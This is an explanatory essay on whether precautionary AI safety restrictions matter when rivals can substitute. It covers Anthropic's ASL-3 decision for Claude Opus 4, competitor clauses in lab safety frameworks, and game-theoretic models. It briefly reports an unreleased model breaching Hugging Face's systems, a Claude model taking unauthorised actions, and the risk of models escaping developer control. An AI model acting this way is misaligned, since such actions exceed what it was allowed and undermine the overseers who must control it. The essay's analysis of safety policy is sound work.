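# Does It Matter If One AI Developer Holds Back? The Argument From Rivals Against Precautionary Restrictions

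## What a precautionary designation is and how the argument against it runs

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Often the tests neither show that a model has such an ability nor rule it out. The developer may then treat the model as dangerous anyway and restrict it until better evidence comes in. This choice is called a precautionary designation. A common objection is that it achieves little because rivals will soon offer something comparable with fewer protections, leaving the cautious company at a disadvantage and the world hardly safer.

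### How a developer decides

Most leading developers have written safety frameworks, which describe how they will make such decisions. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of AI risks. Most frameworks cover cyberattacks, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks differ in the risk thresholds they set, how often they require tests and how much they require of the company.

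The decision usually starts with evaluations, which test what the model can do or what people can do with its help. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability it set in advance. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. These include refusals, filters on questions and answers, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and a thief who has them can run it without any filters.

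*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold before keeping it under ordinary safeguards. They had to map the likely routes to harm and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills for them. They also had to test versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or find prompts that defeat the refusals. If they could not make this case, for example because the tests were inconclusive, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. The company conceded in a footnote that this could go on for a substantial period with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

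### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic applied that rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. A model that crossed it would require protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. All earlier Claude models had run under the lighter ASL-2.

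Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the model's test results, describes a trial that came close to measuring the threshold directly. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources; another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25% and the group with it 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. By itself, the ratio was therefore acceptable, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If those margins are ranges for the true averages, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to more than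 6. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule the danger out.

Its other biological tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Level of concern set in advance | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model working as an agent | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| 33 knowledge questions on biological weapons | Beats experts on more than 80% of them | Beat experts on 17 |
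| Virology questions with images | Matches the expert average of 22.1% | Passed, but so had the previous model |
| DNA designs that evade screening by gene-synthesis firms | One viable design that evades several screening methods | None |

Specialists who questioned Claude Opus 4 over three days found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. One internal team wrote up the evidence, a second criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided to release the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% in the planning trial and stayed under ASL-2.

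Before the results were in, the company had also resolved to put stronger protections on its next top model whether or not they proved necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company made this decision after its previous release, so that it could have the protections ready in time and start finding their faults. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave TIME a plainer reason. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes him as wanting to "bias towards caution" where the company could not exclude the risk of helping a novice terrorist.

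Anthropic kept the model on general sale under ASL-3. Additional AI models, called classifiers, read what users typed and what Claude answered, and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions. Anthropic also listed more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The classifiers required some extra computing for every exchange, which the company called moderate, and blocked some harmless questions by mistake. Anthropic reserved the right to drop the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

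Later tests did not settle whether the risk was high or low. Nine months on, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity": its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it had supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had been released by the time such studies finished. The same month, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a different threshold, for automating AI research. A precautionary designation and the burdens it brings can therefore last for years. By Anthropic's own account, its uncertainty also made a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

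### Marginal risk, absolute risk and counterfactual impact

The objection from rivals depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse. Absolute risk is the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and lists several possible baselines: what people can do without the model, the models of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Counterfactual impact applies to actions rather than models, and is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it.

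Some invented figures show how much these can differ. Suppose that in a world without modern AI models, the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year is 10 in 1,000. The riskiest models already on the market raise it to 30 in 1,000. A developer has a new model that would raise it to 40 in 1,000 if released with no extra protection.

The absolute risk after release is 40 in 1,000. The marginal risk is 30 in 1,000 against a pre-AI baseline (the world without modern models) and 10 in 1,000 against a post-AI baseline (the world with the models already available). Both marginal figures are correct, but a developer that wants its model to look safe will prefer the post-AI figure.

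Now suppose the developer withholds the model for the year. If nobody else has anything like it, the risk stays at 30, and the counterfactual impact of withholding is 10 in 1,000. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model after six months, and would have done so anyway, the risk stays at the lower rate for only half the year and the impact falls to 5. If the rival needs only one month, the impact is less than 1. The model is just as dangerous in the last case as in the first, but the lead time, the period between the developer's having a capability and a comparable one being available elsewhere, is shorter.

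A precautionary designation further reduces the expected benefit of withholding the model, because the model may not have the dangerous capability. If there is an even chance that it doesn't, the expected benefit halves, while the drawbacks of withholding it stay the same.

Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4 against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. That baseline does not change when a rival releases something new, so the designation did not depend on what other companies were selling.

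### The substitution argument

The substitution argument is that withholding a model does little because users, including dangerous ones, will turn to a rival's model. It has four premises and a conclusion, and each is disputed separately.

1. **A comparable model will soon be available elsewhere.** The dispute is over how many months "soon" means, and over how much of the rivals' progress comes from the leader itself. One route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If rivals depend on it, a leader that keeps its model back also slows them down.
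2. **That model will have weaker safeguards.** This depends on whether other developers copy a cautious one, and on whether competition pushes every company's thresholds down.
3. **Dangerous users will switch to it.** The evidence to look for is what past restrictions kept out of the wrong hands, and for how long.
4. **Restriction is costly.** Here the question is what developers and their legitimate customers have actually lost.
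5. **So restriction by one developer is not worth its cost.** Even someone who grants all four premises can resist this step. It assumes that the only thing that counts is the change in total risk, and it needs a baseline from which to measure that change.

The reasoning fits best in debates about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That claim is hard to dispute, but showing that a particular model's abilities really are accessible elsewhere at a given time is difficult, and the same paper observes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this kind.

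The premise about switching depends on three conditions. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group, set them out while asking when a company could safely lower its protections to a competitor's level. Bad actors must know that the riskier model exists and what it can do. They must be able to move to it easily, which is less likely if they are used to a finished product and the alternative is a set of weights they have to run themselves. And having both models must give them nothing that one alone would not. The GovAI team judges, without measurements, that the first two conditions are questionable and the last is unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can do more harm together. A state laboratory would probably meet the conditions easily, but the ASL-3 threshold concerns amateurs, who are the most likely to use whatever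 model they already know.

The argument also does not cover every kind of harm. It was made for misuse, where a determined person looks for help and needs to find it only once. With accidents, such as a model giving bad medical advice, more users mean more people harmed, and a worse model elsewhere does not reduce that harm. Similarly, the risk that a model escapes its developer's control can grow with the number of models. In the GovAI team's illustration, two models that each carry a 1% chance of escape could double the probability.

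The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because they show that the benefit of restriction is small but not that the drawbacks outweigh it. With the invented figures used earlier and a rival one month behind, withholding lowers the chance of an attack by about 0.8 in 1,000. If such an attack would kill a million people, withholding prevents about 800 deaths in expectation, or 400 if there is only an even chance that the danger is real. To prevent that many deaths, a company could reasonably spend a good deal on extra computing and accept annoying some customers. It is harder to say whether it should give up a product or its place among the leading developers.

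### Three different acts

The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the developer proposes to do, which people on both sides often leave unsaid. Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 listed the options in order of increasing severity. Anthropic would give a model that needed ASL-3 protections either those protections or a quick substitute, such as blocking answers on one subject. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a less capable one. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the withdrawn one until its security was adequate.

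**Adding safeguards** costs the developer the least of these options, since the model stays on sale and most customers notice nothing. Anthropic later found it had been able to introduce ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, so the premise about cost is weakest here. The company doubts that this will stay true, because the protections it had envisaged for more capable models might prove impossible without collective action.

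A developer that withholds a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gives up revenue and denies the model to legitimate users, including those who would use it for defence. It can still study the model or give people it trusts access to it. The length of the developer's lead matters most here, because the benefit of withholding lasts only until someone else releases an equivalent model.

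**Pausing development** requires the largest sacrifice, and the case against it is partly a different argument, concerned more with who will be building the most advanced models in a few years than with where a terrorist goes for help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument also depends on the premise that the developer would use its position better than whoever replaced it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place.

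Some people accept the substitution argument and conclude that restraint by one developer changes little, at least where the restraint is expensive. Others draw the milder conclusion that safeguards should depend on what rivals do, and several frameworks now contain competitor clauses to that effect. One group of critics disputes the premises and argues that restraint still gains time, sets a precedent and produces information. Another rejects the final step, arguing that a developer is responsible for what its own model does even if someone else's would have done the same.

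## The case that restraint by one developer changes little

Anthropic itself made this case in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause alone if it could not provide adequate protections. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which everyone would gain if all developers held back, but one that holds back alone achieves little.

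### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It now argued that what matters to society is the total risk of an AI catastrophe, which depends on many developers. It warned that pausing alone might even raise that total, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, presumably because it would lack the most advanced models to study. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

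According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

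Anthropic applied this reasoning to only some of its commitments. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whatever others do, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against AI help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that every developer be able to withstand attackers backed by leading states. It promises less than this itself, including ambitious security research and complete logs of its AI development, because it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI that advanced. The argument from rivals therefore led Anthropic to drop only its most demanding promises.

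Anthropic also set conditions on its own use of this argument. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because other companies' models are risky too, it must get its board's approval, publish a comparison with those companies, and say what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

In another 2026 report, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of their most advanced models. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company thinks a pause by one laboratory would accomplish "much less". This claim is weaker than Kaplan's, since such a pause may still accomplish something.

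### When only the least protected model counts

A simple model shows when restraint by one developer would accomplish nothing at all. Suppose several developers offer models of equal ability with different safeguards. For each model *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year if dangerous users work with that model. If those users always find the least protected model and choose it, the total risk *R* is the largest of the individual risks:

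*R* = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

The figures below are invented risks for three developers, A, B and C, in chances per 1,000. Developer A is considering safeguards that would lower its own risk to 2 in 1,000.

| Situation | A | B | C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is not the riskiest | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| The same, after A adds safeguards | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| A is the riskiest | 12 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
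| The same, after A adds safeguards | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

When A starts at 6, neither its safeguards nor withholding the model altogether would change the total risk, because dangerous users were going to C anyway. When A starts at 12, the same safeguards cut A's own risk by 10 but lower the total by only 3. A would have lowered the total just as much by stopping at 9, the level of the next-riskiest model. Some people therefore conclude that a developer should match its rivals' safeguards and go no further.

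The formula also shows why a developer might refuse to act alone and still want an agreement. Suppose A's risk stays at 6 in 1,000 while B's and C's are both 9 in 1,000. Neither B nor C can lower the total by itself, but if both cut their risk to 6 or below, the total falls by 3 in 1,000, to 6.

The example with A at 12 matters most for precautionary designations. A developer usually applies one to its newest and strongest model, when rivals may have nothing equal to it. If the model is dangerous, that developer is probably the riskiest, and holding back lowers the total until a rival catches up. Under the formula, a developer has much less reason to hold back if its model is already well protected and no better than several others. The formula also relies on the assumption that dangerous users know every model and move freely between them, which may not be true.

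### The lowest dyke

Economists call this structure a weakest-link public good. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, and economists usually assume that its amount is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described goods whose amount is instead the smallest contribution. His example, which the economist Michael Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along one stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest. An inhabitant who wants a high dyke gains nothing by building it higher than the neighbour's, and if the neighbour builds none, any dyke is a waste of money.

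A version with two players gives each a benefit of 2 if both build, at a cost of 1 each.

| | Neighbour builds | Neighbour does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | You gain 1, neighbour gains 1 | You lose 1, neighbour gains 0 |
| **You do not build** | You gain 0, neighbour loses 1 | Both gain 0 |

Neither neighbour can benefit from the other's work without building too, because the one who shirks also floods. You therefore do best to do whatever you expect your neighbour to do, and building is worth it if you think they are more than 50% likely to build. If there are ten neighbours who decide independently and all of them must build, each would have to be about 93% likely to do so. Acting alone is therefore a bad choice in a field with many developers, even if nearly all of them mean well.

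Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by shirking no matter what the other does. Prisoners therefore need someone to enforce a bargain. The dyke game is more hopeful, because islanders who trust one another will build. The games differ in what a developer gains by carrying on while the others hold back. In the table that gain is 0. If the developer could instead win customers worth more than 1, shirking would always be the better choice, and the dyke game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

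AI companies' situation is probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms because many of them fall on third parties, and that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster ones. If so, good intentions and public promises will not be enough. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety case, ideally under national regulation.

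Brooks objects that the islanders could instead build walls around their own land. On a square island split between two people, each has a coast two sides long and would need a wall three sides long. The wall costs more, but it works whatever the neighbour does. Safeguards against accidents, such as bad medical advice, work the same way. But a developer can't protect its customers from an epidemic that somebody starts with another company's model, which is the kind of harm most precautionary designations are meant to prevent.

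### The most optimistic developer decides

The weakest-link argument allows for selfish developers, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a problem arises even when everyone wants only the common good. They imagine several agents, each able to take some step that would affect everyone. If all of them act on their own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, because their estimates of its value will differ and the most optimistic agent can act alone.

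Suppose that releasing a model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to release them has a 10% chance of wrongly believing the opposite. With one such developer, the chance of a release is 10%. If the developers' mistakes are independent, the chance is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. If one of the ten promises never to release the weights, the chance falls from 65% to 61%.

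The unilateralist's curse therefore supports the claim that one developer's restraint changes little, but not the claim that it changes nothing. It also applies better to releasing an open-weight model, which is final, than to serving a model from a company's own computers, because the company can withdraw the model after discovering a mistake.

The curse also gives the optimist a reason to hesitate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer that is alone in thinking a release is safe should suspect that it is mistaken. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents give weight to the rest of the group's views. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points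 out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support this principle. But even someone who rejects the principle can see a problem with treating other developers' likely mistakes as permission to release. If each of the ten developers released the model because there was a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine would, the release would be certain.

### Whether restraint can make things worse

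Kaplan's remark that stopping would help nobody is a claim that restraint has no effect. Anthropic goes further in its policy, warning that a pause could make the world less safe. The two claims require different assumptions, but people often move from one to the other without noticing.

Restraint by one developer has no effect only if rivals offer equally capable models at the same time, dangerous users are willing to switch to them, and the developer that holds back was not the riskiest. Rivals must also act as they would have otherwise. Under those conditions restraint is useless but harmless, because lowering one developer's number in the formula can never raise the maximum.

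Restraint can backfire only if it raises another developer's risk. In the earlier example, A starts at 12 and C at 9. When A withdraws its model, its customers move to C, which spends the extra money on a more powerful model with the same weak safeguards. If C's risk rises to 14, overall risk has gone from 12 to 14 and the withdrawal was a mistake. If it rises only to 11, the withdrawal still helped. Restraint therefore backfires only when the rivals' reaction outweighs the danger that the developer removed.

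A developer can also do harm by losing its influence, which is Anthropic's point about safety research. The loss matters only if the pause is long enough for the developer to lose its place among the leaders, if the research needs the latest models, and if whoever takes its place is less careful. Anthropic gave no figures for these conditions. A pause of a few weeks would hardly meet the first, and the developer could go on studying the models it already had. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar point about time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI safely, and thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He wants the industry to slow down together, which would spare careful companies a commercial loss and preserve the United States' lead.

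Staying at the front also has a drawback that the backfire claim must take into account. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". As evidence of the pull, he says that recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice told the companies they had turned down, which then became much more interested in it. This is an executive's account of his own firm's influence, so it deserves some caution. But if it is true, it undermines the claim that restraint has no effect, because that claim requires rivals to ignore what the careful developer does. Anyone who thinks that rivals would speed up if Anthropic stopped, or that they copy its good practices, must accept that they might copy its restraint too.

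Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Yet Anthropic has continued to hold back alone in smaller ways. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by a Claude model. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

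The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a small but helpful effect. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. But he disagrees with Amodei about pausing, and would stop AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

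## The case for tying safeguards to what rivals do

Some developers have looked for a position between holding back alone and going ahead regardless. They promise safeguards but reserve the right to relax them if a rival has an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, or they promise to do more once their rivals do. Both are competitor clauses. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with a published safety framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their own models with competitors'.

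The dyke game shows why making a promise conditional might help. Suppose an islander who shirks while the neighbour builds gains 1.5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If you promise to build whatever happens, your neighbour gets 1 by building and 1.5 by shirking, and therefore shirks. If you promise to build only if your neighbour does, your neighbour gets nothing by shirking, because you will shirk too, and so does better to build. Between AI developers, this works only if each can see what the other is doing, can respond before the other has gained much, and believes the other's promise. Most criticism of competitor clauses is about whether developers can see and believe one another well enough.

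### Six companies' clauses

The table summarises the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

| Company and date of wording | Trigger | Proof required | Disclosure | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | None specified | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI and presses the US government to regulate | None |
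| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | OpenAI announces the change and shares information to show that it still meets the floor | Stronger safeguards than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | None specified | None in the clause | None |
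| Meta, February 2025 | The threat would arise even without Meta's model | None specified | None in the clause | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | None specified | None in the clause | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | None specified | None in the clause | None |

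OpenAI set itself the most conditions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. If a rival has such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area of capability, but only if it meets every condition in the table.

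OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions, where those conditions do not apply. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI tells the group to weigh, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's poorly protected model could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without any public announcement.

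Meta counts a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice. If two companies applied this test literally and released equally dangerous models at the same time, each could say that the catastrophe would be possible without its own model, and neither model would count as critical.

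Google DeepMind has narrowed its clause. In February 2025 the company said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. The remaining exception covers security against theft, although the company still says that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Microsoft and Amazon have the vaguest wording. Microsoft at least mentions open-weight models, while Amazon's only example of an existing tool is internet search.

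The clauses also take effect at different points. At OpenAI, and at Anthropic under its old policy, a rival's release changes only the safeguards the company requires, not its finding that a model is dangerous. At Meta, and probably at Microsoft and Amazon, a rival's release can change the finding, so the company might never make a precautionary designation. That is harder for outsiders to notice, because the company would report that its model had not reached the threshold.

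### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It now applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rival no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger itself, so it might lower its safeguards. This wording was still in force in May 2025, when the company put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. As GovAI points out, the clause was in a footnote,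 but it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

Anthropic's old policy began with demanding safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals did not keep up. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards in place of its most demanding measures, and promises more only if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Anthropic attributed the change to the collective action problem described earlier. The new conditions are in Appendix A of the policy, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out three scenarios.

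In one, Anthropic is ahead. It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop another. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only as long as the company believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic therefore still has a duty to pause alone in the situation where holding back does the most good under the weakest-link formula, when its model is the riskiest and no rival offers a substitute. It should also lose no more than its lead, because the duty ends when the others catch up.

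In another scenario, every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying if necessary. If even one of these competitors can't make that argument, this obligation doesn't apply.

In the remaining scenario, a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything. GovAI welcomed this commitment as support for a "race to the top" and urged other companies to promise the same. Of the three scenarios, only this one applies to today's models regardless of their capability.

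The other two duties have a very high threshold. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Even a large lead in biology would not trigger either duty. For chemical and biological weapons, the company relies on its unconditional promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

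Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay when it is level with its competitors and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic expected to be in this situation when it rewrote the policy. In April 2026, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model mainly because other companies' models are risky too, the decision must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if it thinks they add little to the risk others have already created.

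### OpenAI's clause since August 2026

OpenAI is changing its Preparedness Framework too. By July 2026 it was public that one of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that another upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release, but did not say whether it would keep the competitor clause.

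OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the existing framework was still in use on 1 September, when the company confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a further framework, still in progress, that would require structured evidence of safety before a major training run could continue.

GovAI's analyses from October 2025 and March 2026 don't report any company using its clause to lower its safeguards. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept all its existing protections when it rewrote its policy. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that companies haven't relaxed safeguards because of rivals, since four of the companies' clauses contain no promise to disclose their use. OpenAI has promised to announce a use of its clause, and Anthropic's old policy would have required at least a statement about the overall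 risk.

The Astra case is limited evidence of how a company behaves under pressure. On 7 August, before the tests were conclusive, OpenAI decided that the model might be at the Critical level and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI did not cite its rivals as a reason to do less. However, it may not have been able to use its clause on rivals, which would have required another developer to have a Critical model with weaker safeguards.

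### What European rules allow

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Williams and colleagues read the Code as treating security and safety measures differently. Security measures (Commitment 6) protect a model from theft, and developers may apparently take open-weight models into account when setting them. A company could argue that its model needs less protection from theft because anyone can already download one that is just as dangerous. It is unclear whether a company may compare itself with competitors at all when setting safety measures (Commitment 5), such as refusals and filters.

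Treating security differently from safety measures makes some sense. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free, so weaker security adds little risk. Safety measures also guard against accidents, and the substitution argument does not apply to those. The permission to weaken security is also fairly narrow, because the comparison is with models that anyone can download. A competitor's poorly secured closed model would not obviously qualify, although Google DeepMind's phrase "publicly available models" might be broad enough to include it.

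OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that covers its legal duties in California and the EU. Its rule on releasing models makes no exception for what rivals do. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards have reduced it. The company also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, for practices that may go beyond the law. The clause is therefore part of a voluntary policy, and using it would not by itself release OpenAI from its legal duties.

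### Judging a rival from outside

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company has to know what its rival's model can do, how well the rival protects it, and how its own response would change the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these is very hard to establish, and that the frameworks do not explain how companies would do this.

Developers can find it hard to judge the capability of even their own models. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. An outsider has to rely largely on what the rival publishes, which may be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. Testing the rival's model directly only partly solves the problem, because if the model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester may not know whether it could have helped. The dangerous mistake at this stage is to overestimate the rival's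 model and relax safeguards in response to a threat that does not exist.

The rival's safeguards are even less visible. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and a model's answers do not show everything its developer did before release. Two companies may also get the same protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to have no rigorous way of measuring even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's reliably. The likely mistake here is to miss some of the rival's protections.

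The effect on total risk depends on which developer dangerous users choose. In the earlier example with three developers, suppose A has reduced its risk to 2 in 1,000 and C is still at 9. If all dangerous users go to C, A can let its risk rise to 8 without changing the total. But if a third of them stay with A because they know it best, the total is roughly a weighted average, and it rises from about 6.7 to 8.7 in 1,000. A would still meet OpenAI's floor, since its safeguards would be better than C's. Whether it met the condition on overall risk would depend on what counts as a "meaningful" increase, which OpenAI does not define. Small increases could also add up across the industry.

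The chance of a mistake grows with each of the three judgements. If a company had an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. The mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because the company making the judgements would save money by relaxing its safeguards. Williams and colleagues expect competition to reinforce companies' tendency to think well of their own protections and badly of others'.

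Anthropic's reversal of its clause did not remove this problem. If Anthropic overestimates its rivals' models, it will conclude that it has no clear lead. If it underestimates their safeguards, it will conclude that they are not all being careful. In either case, it need not delay. The reversal did change what happens when the evidence is poor. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has weaker ones. Anthropic must delay only if it has strong or clear evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, in which case it is free to proceed. OpenAI's clause is closer in this respect to a precautionary designation, which puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to do less.

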